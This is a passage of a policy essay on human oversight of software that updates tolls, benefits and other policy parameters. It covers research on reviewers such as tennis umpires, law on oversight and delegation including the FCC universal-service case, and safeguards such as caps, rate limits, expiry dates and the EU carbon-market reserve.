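A toll operator can blame the software if she approves a bad toll, but not if she rejects a good one and causes a traffic jam. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on how such incentives affect people, using professional tennis, where a machine reviews human decisions. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Hawk-Eye had already recorded matches at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls, so the study could compare umpires' accuracy in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it.

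With review, umpires became more willing to call close balls "in". When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they wrongly called it "in" about 25 percent of the time without review, and review raised that rate by 8.6 percentage points. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is usually harder to correct. It stops play, so someone must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, and players can dispute that decision.

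The umpires did not become careless once a machine could correct them. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they could observe both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls was somewhat smaller and much less certain. They found further support within matches, where umpires responded to a public correction by changing their later close calls in the direction that would avoid the same mistake.

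If people respond to review in this way, an authority that investigates every override but no approvals should expect its operators to approve more tolls, including some bad ones. Almog and colleagues also cite research by Albright on bail, which found that recommendations for leniency changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has some protection if the defendant commits another crime. But the staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores despite the extra trouble, so incentives alone do not determine whether people follow a recommendation.

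### How much one reviewer can change

Reviewers who rarely intervene can still have considerable power. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the people who choose an algorithm and its goals, such as ministers, and those who review its recommendations, such as caseworkers. The paper tests the relationship between the two groups on a standard set of 506 records about housing in Boston. Software predicted whether homes in an area were expensive, with penalties if its predictions depended on the proportion of Black residents or on the property tax rate. The sizes of the two penalties represented the ministers' values.

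Many other combinations of penalties would have changed at most 1 percent of the predictions, which is only about five records in this dataset. A reviewer who could alter 1 percent of decisions could therefore turn the results of one set of values into those of another. A less dramatic reading is that a wide range of values led to almost the same decisions.

On the toll road, changing 1 percent of updates, or 24 a day, would matter a great deal. An operator who changed 24 in a row on one stretch of road in the evening would control its toll for 144 minutes, which could be the entire rush hour. The authority could still truthfully report that 99 percent of updates had taken effect unchanged.

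The problem can arise even when reviewers have good intentions. In another test, Tschiatschek and colleagues divided the records between local reviewers, who corrected some of the predictions to match the true answers. Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent, but the measure of dependence on racial composition worsened from 6.65 to 7.99. Each correction was accurate, but together they moved the results away from what the ministers had wanted. Toll operators could have similar trouble if each kept her own lane moving by pushing traffic onto a colleague's road.

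### From individual cases to policy parameters

Most of this research concerns decisions about individuals, and some of it doesn't apply well to policy parameters. The hotline staff in Allegheny County knew things about a family that the software did not. A toll applies to everyone, so its operator has no case file to read. She may know that a concert is about to end or that a nearby bridge has closed, and her judgment could be very useful on such an evening, but she can use it without examining the other 2,399 updates.

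The research also measures mistakes in a way that may not apply to policy updates. A tennis ball lands either in or out, but no comparable fact determines the right toll. Almog and colleagues point out that even for bail, calling a release a mistake requires a view of how to weigh the risk of releasing people against the harm of detaining them. Judges who detain more people than a risk score recommends may be prejudiced or bad at predicting, or they may care more about preventing crime than the score's designers did. If researchers count every departure from the system's goal as an error, an official who has noticed that the goal is wrong will look like a poor reviewer.

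Bainbridge's points about attention and skill apply better to toll lanes, because running one is more like running an industrial plant than judging a defendant. The incentives should be similar too. Racial bias would work differently, since an operator does not see who is paying, but she could still favour some neighbourhoods.

Lack of time is a smaller problem for parameters that rarely change, such as a yearly tax rate or Greece's grey list. But more time would not help a minister who does not understand the proposal or does not want to oppose it.

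Green recommends relying mainly on people when a decision needs a lot of discretion, and mainly on the algorithm when a decision needs little discretion and careful testing has shown that the algorithm is trustworthy. In the second case, he thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Moving a toll from $4.20 to $4.35 seems to be that kind of decision. Choosing between a $6 cap and a $40 cap clearly needs more discretion, but people who review updates one at a time have no occasion to make that choice.

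### Why people may trust a nominal reviewer

Even a reviewer who changes nothing might make people more willing to accept a policy. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how the public sees different ways of deciding the European Union's annual budget. They gave 572 volunteers from a German online panel a short text and the same chart of how much money would go to each area. One group read that politicians had made the decision, as they do now. Another read that an AI system had made it alone. A third read that the system had suggested a budget, which politicians then passed.

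The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

| What people rated | Politicians passing the AI's suggestions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens have a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Whether the process is fair and appropriate | No reliable difference | −0.35 |
| Whether it will achieve its goals | No reliable difference | −0.22 |
| Whether they accept the decision | No reliable difference | −0.35 |

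The volunteers saw the mixed arrangement as about as good as the existing one in most respects, though less democratic. They rated the AI alone lower on everything, even though the budget was identical. The volunteers were not representative of the German public or of Europe, and 59 percent had a university-level education. They were also judging a hypothetical procedure they had just read about.

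The text did not specify how closely politicians examined the AI's suggestions before passing them. It would fit both a parliament that spent months on the budget and one that approved it in five minutes. Green argues that human oversight gives people a false sense of security, because it reassures them about an algorithm without correcting its faults. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers, but when critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review. Starke and Lünich's results suggest that such assurances could work. Researchers could test whether the public cares about real control by telling some participants that politicians had changed a third of the suggestions and others that they had changed none.

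### Who gets the blame

A nominal reviewer also gives an agency someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of an Air France jet, and how journalists covered them. Elish found that people may hold an operator responsible for events the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person, as EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains in presenting her work.

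The Air France crash shows how this connects with Bainbridge's argument. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the system that gave the pilots control when they were least prepared for it.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a poor investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies that built it had more power than the detective over whether Detroit used it.

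If software charged drivers a $40 toll by mistake, reporters would ask who had approved it, and the authority could name an operator who might have had 36 seconds to review it. Having an operator to hold responsible would make it harder to ask why the board had not set a cap.

### Checking fewer updates more carefully

An authority could review a random sample of updates after the tolls have taken effect. At ten minutes each, 24 updates a day would take four hours, so one person could review them and still have time to ask questions. Before seeing the system's toll, she could also write down what she would have charged. Green reports that making people commit to a preliminary decision first can improve how they use algorithms.

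Checking a sample of updates finds common faults much sooner than rare ones. If 5 percent of toll updates are faulty, a day's 24 checks have a 71 percent chance of including at least one faulty update. If one in 1,000 is faulty, a month of checks at the same rate has only about a 51 percent chance. By the time a reviewer finds a fault, drivers have paid the wrong toll, but the authority can refund them and correct the rule.

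Alerts can help with the rare faults. Bainbridge thought operators need alarms for any unlikely event they must notice quickly, and that an automatic system should monitor unusual movements in what it controls. Software could hold back the most unusual 1 percent of tolls, again 24 a day, and keep the previous toll in force until someone has checked the new one. This would probably catch a sudden jump to $40, but it could miss a toll that rises by 5 cents a week, or $2.60 a year, unless the software also compares each toll with last year's. Bainbridge warned that too many alarms confuse people, and asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working. Checking a random sample of updates would partly address the second problem, because the sample includes updates that did not set off an alert.

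Under both methods, reviewers still look at tolls one at a time, so they could easily miss that the system was gradually pricing out one suburb's commuters. Correcting that would mean changing the rule, which is a decision for periodic review rather than for the operator.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The agency would test this oversight first with members of the public, then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

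A toll road authority could show its operators a week of past updates with some faulty ones mixed in, and count how many faults they caught and how many sound tolls they rejected. Bainbridge foresaw that adding artificial failures to a working system would make operators stop trusting it. Running the test in training would avoid this problem. If the operators caught only a few of the faults, the board could not honestly tell drivers that human review protected them. It would then have to lower the cap, use a simpler formula or go back to setting tolls by hand.

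Few agencies could show that their existing officials meet this standard when setting tolls or benefits without software. The standard also works less well for learning systems. Operators who passed the test in March would have learned to recognise the faults of the March version, but by September the system might be choosing tolls differently. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring how officials use an algorithm after approval. Agencies would also have to repeat the test whenever a learning system's behaviour had changed enough to make the old results unreliable, and somebody would have to decide how much change requires a new test.

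## What the law requires of a delegated update

Laws that require human oversight of algorithms grew largely out of worries about individual cases, such as a refused loan or benefit claim. To see whether these laws also guarantee a human role when a policy parameter changes for everyone, suppose a learning system resets a city's housing allowance each month. In March it lowers the weekly payment from €120 to €110 for all 50,000 recipients, and no official approves the change.

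### Oversight rules in the EU, Canada and the United States

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recipient could argue that her lower payment is such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it applied Article 22 to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

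But the GDPR covers only personal data, and software that works out a general rate from average rents may not use any. Article 22 also has an exception for automated decisions authorised by law, provided the law contains suitable safeguards. The article expressly guarantees human intervention only where the decision rests on a contract or on consent, which are rarely the basis for a public benefit. Even if the recipient got an official to review her case, he could check her household size and the arithmetic, but he would still apply the same €110.

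Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what oversight involves. The makers of a "high-risk" system must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act mostly requires a human on the loop, since nobody has to approve each output. The exception is that two people must confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

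These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

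Whether that list covers the housing allowance is debatable. It includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A lawyer could argue that software which cuts everyone's payment reduces benefits, but the wording more naturally describes decisions about particular claimants. Road traffic software is on the list only if it is a safety component, which toll-pricing software normally is not. Setting tax rates is not on the list. The Act does not cover indexation, because software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI.

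Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels, but a department can leave it to the software at the lower two. Departments have to consider effects on communities and ecosystems as well as individuals, so their assessment could include the harm from a lower allowance. But the directive applies to administrative decisions about a client, such as someone applying for a permit, and setting a general rate does not easily fit that description.

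US federal guidance is less tied to individual cases. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. A system that lowered a federal benefit for everyone could meet that definition. The agency would then have to test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memorandum does not bind states and cities, which run most toll roads.

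In a November 2026 statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The call has no legal force and was mainly about AI that improves itself, though it could in principle cover a learning system that sets benefits.

So the GDPR and the Canadian directive mainly protect individuals, and the AI Act mostly does too. The US Supreme Court gave a reason for treating general rules differently in 1915, when it heard a complaint from a property owner in Denver. Officials there had raised the valuation of all taxable property by 40 percent without giving the owners a hearing. The court held that the owners were not entitled to one, because a government could not function if everyone had to be heard about every general rule. Only when officials single out a few people must each of them have a chance to be heard. Justice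 Holmes wrote that people affected by a general rule are protected by their power, "immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". Recipients of the housing allowance have some power over the council that adopted the system, but no council member chose the €110 figure.

Some legal scholars think this is a reason to change what AI law regulates. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators should focus mainly on the policy an AI system carries out, including how it distributes resources, and less on whether the system violates someone's rights. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, similarly find that data protection law gives individuals ways to understand and contest a result, but is poorly suited to effects that appear only in the aggregate.

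### The tariff that a president could adjust

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand that power to anyone else, but it may let others work out the details of a law. The Supreme Court's test for telling the two apart comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States*, a 1928 case about an adjustable tariff.

A 1922 law put a duty of 4 cents a pound on barium dioxide, a chemical. Congress also told the president to adjust duties to equal the difference between American and foreign production costs, by at most 50 percent in either direction. In simplified form:

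duty = US production cost − foreign production cost, kept between 2 and 6 cents

If a pound cost 12 cents to make in the United States and 7 cents abroad, the duty would be 5 cents. If the foreign cost were 4 cents, the difference would be 8 cents, but the duty could not exceed 6 cents. President Coolidge raised the duty to 6 cents, and an importer sued. The court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

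The tariff was close to a fixed formula with a cap, although the president had to establish the costs and proclaim each change. Later courts applied the same "intelligible principle" test to much looser instructions, such as setting "just and reasonable" rates or regulating in the "public interest". The Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for failing that test, both in 1935.

### A phone charge that changes every quarter

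The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, concerns something much closer to automatic updating. American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises communications services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates the charge every quarter:

rate = fund's projected expenses ÷ companies' projected revenue

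If the fund's projected spending is $2 billion and the companies' projected revenue is $8 billion, each company pays 25 percent of its revenue and may pass the charge on to its customers. A private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares the projections. The FCC reviews them and publishes the rate. If the FCC takes no action within 14 days of publication, the rate is "deemed approved".

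In December 2021 the FCC proposed a rate of 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked for 0 percent instead. It and several others argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional. The FCC took no action, and the rate came into effect. A federal appeals court sided with the challengers. It thought that Congress might have given the FCC too much power, and that the FCC might have given the company too much. It did not rule on either point, but held that the combination was unlawful. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

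Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that Congress must set a numerical rate or cap when it lets an agency raise money, since a cap of $5 trillion would meet that requirement without restraining anyone. The law requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which Kagan read as both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive. The law also limits how the FCC can spend the money. The subsidised services can change with technology, but they must still generally be essential, affordable and already used by most households.

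The majority also found that the private company only gives advice, since it may not make policy and has to ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan replied that the figures cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the two bodies may settle disagreements informally beforehand, or the company's task may be too narrow to cause many. That ambiguity helped the agency, so an official who approves everything may satisfy the Constitution even if that official would fail Green's proposed tests of oversight.

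Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by two other justices, regarded the charge as a tax. As far as he could tell, the court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. This charge rose from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change in the law.

Part of that increase came from the formula. In the example above, if the companies' revenue fell to $5.4 billion, the rate would rise from 25 to 37 percent with no extra spending. Revenue from traditional phone services shrank, but Gorsuch calculated that the fund's spending had also nearly doubled since 1998 after adjusting for inflation. Kagan thought 1999 was a fairer starting point because some programmes were only just beginning in 1998. By her figures, the amount collected rose from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

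Gorsuch thought that even a $5 trillion cap would be useful, because every member of Congress would have to tell voters where they stood on it. This is a good argument about accountability, since no member ever had to defend a rate of 37 percent. It is less convincing as a test of how much freedom an agency has, because a law with a very high cap and no criteria would leave the FCC freer than the present law does.

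Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried that if Congress delegates power to an independent agency, whose leaders the president cannot freely dismiss, voters would have no elected official to hold responsible. He did not consider the FCC such an agency.

### When software makes the adjustment

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr, made the best-known argument that learning systems can satisfy these rules, before the FCC case. A learning system needs an objective function, a goal stated mathematically, which is far more precise than phrases the courts have accepted, such as "public interest". Coglianese and Lehr also pointed out that judges distrust delegation to private parties mainly because those parties have interests of their own. In 1936, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that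 let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Software has no interests of its own, and officials would still choose its goal and could stop using it, so they saw it as more like a measuring instrument than a rival decision-maker.

Under the FCC ruling, Congress does not have to set a numerical limit, and courts will not ask how carefully an agency reviews the advice it approves. Both points help the case for delegated updates, but there are still several objections to it.

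First, the intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make a law with no standards constitutional by adopting standards of its own. If Congress told the Treasury to set income tax "in the public interest", the Treasury's engineers could not make up for the law's vagueness by setting ρ to 1 in the welfare function.

A law can also set a precise goal but leave the important policy choice to whoever picks the value of ρ, if the law itself doesn't specify it.

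The comparison with the FCC's private company fails where the rules have gaps. The company has to ask the FCC about unclear cases, but a learning system could resolve them through the correlations it finds, without anyone noticing that the rules had left them open. The firm that sells the software also has financial interests, even though the software itself has none.

It is also unclear whether an automatic update has the agency's approval in the sense the Supreme Court meant. Kagan stressed that the FCC reviews the projections and publishes a rate before the 14 days begin, so by staying silent it only gives up an extra chance to change the rate. When software changes a toll every five minutes, no official does anything comparable. The agency could argue that it approved all the tolls in advance when it adopted the system. That argument is strong if the system applies a fixed formula, because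 the tolls follow from what the agency approved, but weaker if the system has since changed its own rule. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe, the standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review are still tied to human officials.

How much discretion an agency may have also depends on the scope of its power. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, points out that all three main opinions in the FCC case emphasise this, and expects lower courts to develop the idea. Congress could therefore leave more to software that prices one toll lane than to software that sets income tax. Courts also presume that Congress has not delegated decisions of great economic and political significance unless it clearly says so, so the Treasury could hardly use an old, general law to introduce a self-adjusting income tax. If Congress passed a new law that spelled out the goal, the taxes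 the system could change and the limits on them, the Supreme Court's present majority would probably uphold it.

### What EU lawmakers cannot delegate

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU lawmakers can let the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplement or amend "non-essential" elements of a law. The law itself must set the essential elements and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. Lawmakers can reserve the right to revoke that power or to block a measure before it takes effect.

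In 2012 the Court of Justice explained what makes an element essential. It annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, which EU ministers had adopted without the full legislative procedure. The rules covered when guards could stop ships and where they could take the people on board. The court held that they required political choices that involve weighing conflicting interests, and that the legislature must make such choices. The ruling comes close to legally protecting the value-weighing stage.

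Lawmakers can avoid the problem by writing a formula into the law, as they did for the EU's carbon market. Under a rule they amended in 2023, if more than 1,096 million emission permits are in circulation, officials hold back 24 percent of the number in circulation from the next year's auctions. If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, officials release 100 million from the reserve. The Commission counts the permits and publishes the result, but lawmakers made the political choices when they set the thresholds and amounts.

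A learning system that chose the percentages would be much harder to defend. The system might be allowed to refine how officials count the permits, but deciding how strictly to limit emissions involves a conflict between industry, consumers and future generations, so that decision is probably an essential element, which legislators cannot delegate. Article 290 also lets them delegate power only to the Commission, so the Commission would have to adopt the system's result as its own act, which would involve a person at least formally. But Article 290 applies only to EU laws, and governments set most taxes and benefits under national constitutions.

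### Whether each update is a new rule

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 counts a rate that an agency sets for the future as a "rule". Before adopting a rule, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment and explain its decision. The final rule then takes effect at least 30 days after it is published. If every new toll counted as a rule, no federal agency could change a toll every five minutes. The Act exempts rules about benefits, although other laws often require consultation on those.

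When agencies use a fixed formula, they usually consult on it and then let the results change. For example, some American electricity companies charge prices that follow a formula approved by a federal regulator. A federal appeals court explained in 2001 that the formula counts as the approved price, so a company does not need to give new notice each time its costs change. This works because a fixed, predictable formula leaves the company little discretion. Congress has similarly told agencies to raise many fines with inflation every year without the usual notice and comment.

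This reasoning does not apply to a learning system. Suppose the public commented on the housing allowance system when it gave most weight to rents. A year later, the system has learned to give more weight to local wages, and the allowance falls even though rents have not fallen. The objective function has not changed, but people never had a chance to comment on the rule that now determines their payments.

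Programmers can change policy even in software that does not learn. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado benefits system. Some of these rules in effect changed who could get benefits, but the public had no chance to comment because officials regarded the work as programming.

Coglianese and Lehr answer that an agency can explain a system's purpose, design and test performance without having to explain every output. An agency could consult the public on the same information. This is workable, but it has the same weakness as voting on ρ, because people would comment on a method without knowing which rates it would produce.

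Explaining the design also does not fully explain a particular update. An agency can justify a higher indexed pension by saying that prices rose by 3 percent. For the housing allowance, it might only be able to say that the software predicted a better score for €110 than for €120. A court could examine how officials chose the goal and tested the system. But according to the Supreme Court, one purpose of an intelligible principle is to let judges and the public check whether an agency has followed the law. They could not check this if the only evidence that €110 served the law's purpose was the system's own score.

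### Who could go to court

Someone who has paid a higher charge has lost money, which is usually enough to bring a case in the United States. A bigger obstacle is that the rate may change before a court rules. When the Supreme Court ruled on the FCC's charge for the first quarter of 2022, 13 later rates had taken effect. The challengers had paid by then and might have been unable to get a refund. The justices heard the case anyway, under an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for courts to decide. A driver could use the same argument about a toll that changes every five minutes, as long as she expected to use the road again.

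Someone contesting an automatically updated toll would do better to challenge the update rule, because overturning one toll would not prevent the next. People generally have six years to challenge a federal rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the six years start when the rule first harms the person suing, so a company founded in 2026 could contest a formula from 2010. Suing officials for failing to override an update is much harder, because US courts can order a federal agency to act only if the law requires it to take a specific step. If a federal allowance gradually became too low to pay the rent but stayed within the law, recipients could seldom force an increase.

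In the EU, a person who asks the Court of Justice to annul a law normally has to show that it affects her directly and individually. Someone who pays the same rate as everyone else can rarely show this. The conditions are looser for delegated measures that take effect without further steps. She can also sue in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

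## Limits, expiry dates and scheduled review

Courts can rarely make officials reconsider a lawful update, so legislators who want people to revisit decisions have to write that into the policy. Having someone approve every update would not be enough, because each one may be reasonable on its own. Suppose a learning system resets a $4.00 toll every quarter and raises it by 2 percent each time. The first increase is 8 cents, and the later ones look just as harmless. After four years and 16 increases, the toll is 4.00 × 1.02^16 = $5.49, which is 37 percent more than the board approved.

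### Limits on size, speed and total change

When a formula gives a toll above the cap or below the floor, the software charges the cap or the floor instead. A cap therefore works even when nobody is paying attention, but it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. With a $5.00 cap, the toll in the example would reach its limit at the twelfth increase and could stay there for years while traffic got slower. The city could require the board to meet once the toll had been at its cap for two consecutive quarters. Inflation also makes a cap set in dollars stricter every year.

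A rate limit restricts how far a parameter can move in one step. It blocks a jump in the toll to $40 and gives drivers time to object, but a limit of 2 percent a quarter still lets the toll rise by 2 percent every quarter indefinitely. It also slows changes that people want. If a nearby bridge closed and the toll had to rise by 50 percent to keep traffic moving, the increase would take 21 quarters.

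Choosing the rate can be an expensive political decision. In the EU's carbon market, factories get some emission permits free, and officials reduce the number over time, subject to a maximum annual rate. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed adjusting that maximum for some factories. This would give industry about 80 million more permits, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts their value at €6 billion.

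A cumulative limit restricts the total change from a reference value, and its usefulness depends on the value chosen. If the toll may not be more than 10 percent above its level a year earlier, the limit never takes effect, because the four 2 percent increases possible in a year total only 8.2 percent. If the toll may not be more than 10 percent above the last one the board approved, $4.00, the limit is $4.40. The toll reaches $4.33 after a year, and a fifth increase would take it to $4.42. The software cannot make that increase until the board approves a new reference value or changes the rule. The limit fails if the board approves a new value every 15 months without discussion.

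Separate limits can also allow a large combined change. Suppose software is allowed to cut a housing allowance's weekly payment, its income threshold and the number of months people can claim by up to 10 percent each. If it cuts all three by 9 percent, and spending falls in proportion to each, total spending falls by about 25 percent. The council would also need to limit the change in total spending, or how much a typical household can lose.

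### What happens after a stop

A stopping rule suspends updating when a specified event occurs, such as a sensor failure or a target missed for six weeks. Software can detect the event and halt the updates, but a person has to find out what went wrong and decide whether to restart them. The designers also have to choose the toll drivers pay while updates are suspended. Keeping the latest toll is easy but risky, because that toll may be the reason for the stop. Going back to the last toll the board approved is safer, provided the approval is recent.

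Sensitive stopping rules produce false alarms. If software watches 20 unrelated indicators, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 18 percent. The board would face about two needless stops a year, and after a few it might restart the system without checking. If the board made the rule much less sensitive, the rule might never stop the system.

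### Expiry dates and what they prompt

A sunset clause or a review date applies even if nothing unusual has happened. If legislators do nothing, a policy with a sunset clause ends, while one with only a review date continues.

The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on what expires. If a city's whole housing allowance lapsed, thousands of households would lose their payments, so the council would probably renew it in a hurry, whatever it thought of the software. If only the power to update automatically lapsed, a weekly payment of €110 would stay at €110 and the council could take its time. Inflation would gradually reduce what the payment could buy, so the council would still be under some pressure to decide.

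Supporters of temporary laws hope that an expiry date will make legislators collect evidence and reconsider the policy. The worry is that legislators will renew such laws out of habit. Well-known cases give some support to both views. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, an Israeli legal scholar, has empirically studied the value of temporary legislation as a tool for better regulation.

The British income tax is formally temporary. Parliament brought it back in 1842 for three years and has kept it ever since, though it must still renew the tax every year. Nobody seriously expects it to lapse, but the yearly finance bill gives members a chance to argue about rates and allowances.

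In 2003 Israel passed a temporary law that prevented most Palestinians in the occupied territories from settling in Israel with their Israeli spouses. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, kept extending it until July 2021, when an extension failed in a 59–59 vote, partly because opposition parties that favoured the policy wanted to defeat the new government. The Knesset passed a similar law the following March. The expiry date had forced the Knesset to decide whether to keep the law, but party tactics determined the result as much as any judgment of how the law had worked.

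An expiry date does not guarantee a vote either, because opponents of a temporary law can let it lapse by keeping renewal off the agenda. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, and the House of Representatives never voted on renewal.

### The EU carbon market's reserve

The EU's Emissions Trading System requires power plants, factories and some other businesses to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The 2008 economic crisis and a supply of foreign credits left far more permits in circulation than companies needed. In 2015 legislators created the market stability reserve, which since 2019 has adjusted the number of permits sold at auction. *Potential impacts of lowering the ETS LRF* (2026), by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, describes the current rules.

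| Permits in circulation | What officials do |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Withhold 24 percent of the number in circulation from auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Fewer than 400 million | Release 100 million from the reserve |

The second row prevents a sudden jump in the number of permits withheld. Before legislators added it in 2023, officials withheld nothing if just under 833 million permits were in circulation, but 200 million if the total was just over. Under the second row, they withhold only the excess over 833 million. That excess reaches 263 million when 1,096 million permits are in circulation, which is also 24 percent of the total, so there is no jump when the 24 percent rule takes over.

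The rule set the number of permits to withhold after the 2024 and 2025 counts, so no official had to choose it. For 2024 the Commission counted 1,148 million permits in circulation, and the rule withheld 276 million, according to an official notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* reports a 2025 count of 1,023 million. That count brought the second row into use for the first time. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) puts the resulting withdrawal at 190.5 million, whereas 24 percent would have been 246 million.

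Legislators also decided in 2018 that permits in the reserve above a certain number would become invalid from 2023. The reserve held over 3 billion permits at the end of 2022, and 2.5 billion of them became invalid the next day, according to Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records a total of 3.2 billion cancelled by the end of 2024.

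The reserve's rule treats a large number of permits in circulation as a sign of oversupply, but companies may be saving permits because they expect a shortage. Their savings cause the reserve to take in and cancel more permits, which makes the future shortage worse and gives companies a reason to save even more. CE Delft cites an argument by Michael Pahle and colleagues that the reserve, which was meant to stabilise the market, may have become a way of tightening the limit on emissions. That may be good climate policy, but legislators had voted for thresholds and percentages, not for cancelling 3.2 billion permits. A cumulative limit, such as one requiring a vote before each further billion, would have let them decide whether to cancel more.

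The reserve's law has review dates instead. According to Better Regulation, a legal information service, the Commission had to review the reserve within three years of its start and must do so every five years after that, paying particular attention to the thresholds and the percentage. It must also monitor the reserve continuously, so it can propose changes at any time.

On 1 April 2026, after EU leaders had raised concerns about energy prices, the Commission proposed ending the cancellation of permits so that the reserve would have more to release when they became scarce in the mid-2030s. It made the proposal without a separate impact assessment. CE Delft estimated that the reserve would grow to 800 million permits instead of 400 million, causing 200 to 600 million tonnes of extra emissions.

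*Carbon Theatre* (Ďurana, Stagnaro and Andersen, 2026) calls the proposal a political signal with no practical effect, because the conditions for releasing permits are almost impossible to meet in the present market. CE Delft does not expect releases until about 2035, so the two analyses disagree less than they seem to. It will be years before anyone knows whether this safeguard works.

Legislators did not accept the Commission's version. On 20 October their negotiators agreed to keep cancellation and raise the limit from 400 to 700 million permits (*EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, The Brussels Times, 2026). CE Delft had recommended a similar compromise, but with a limit of about 480 million and a more flexible release rule. The European Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (*A higher threshold for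 cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, Votemap). The Council, which represents national governments, had already committed to endorsing it.

### Which choices stayed political

A wider review has meanwhile reopened most of the other numbers. In July 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the share withheld from 24 percent to 12 percent, starting in 2028. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, points out that 12 percent was the original rate. Legislators doubled it in 2018 for the period until 2023, then extended the higher rate to 2030. The Commission's proposal would end the higher rate before that extension expires.

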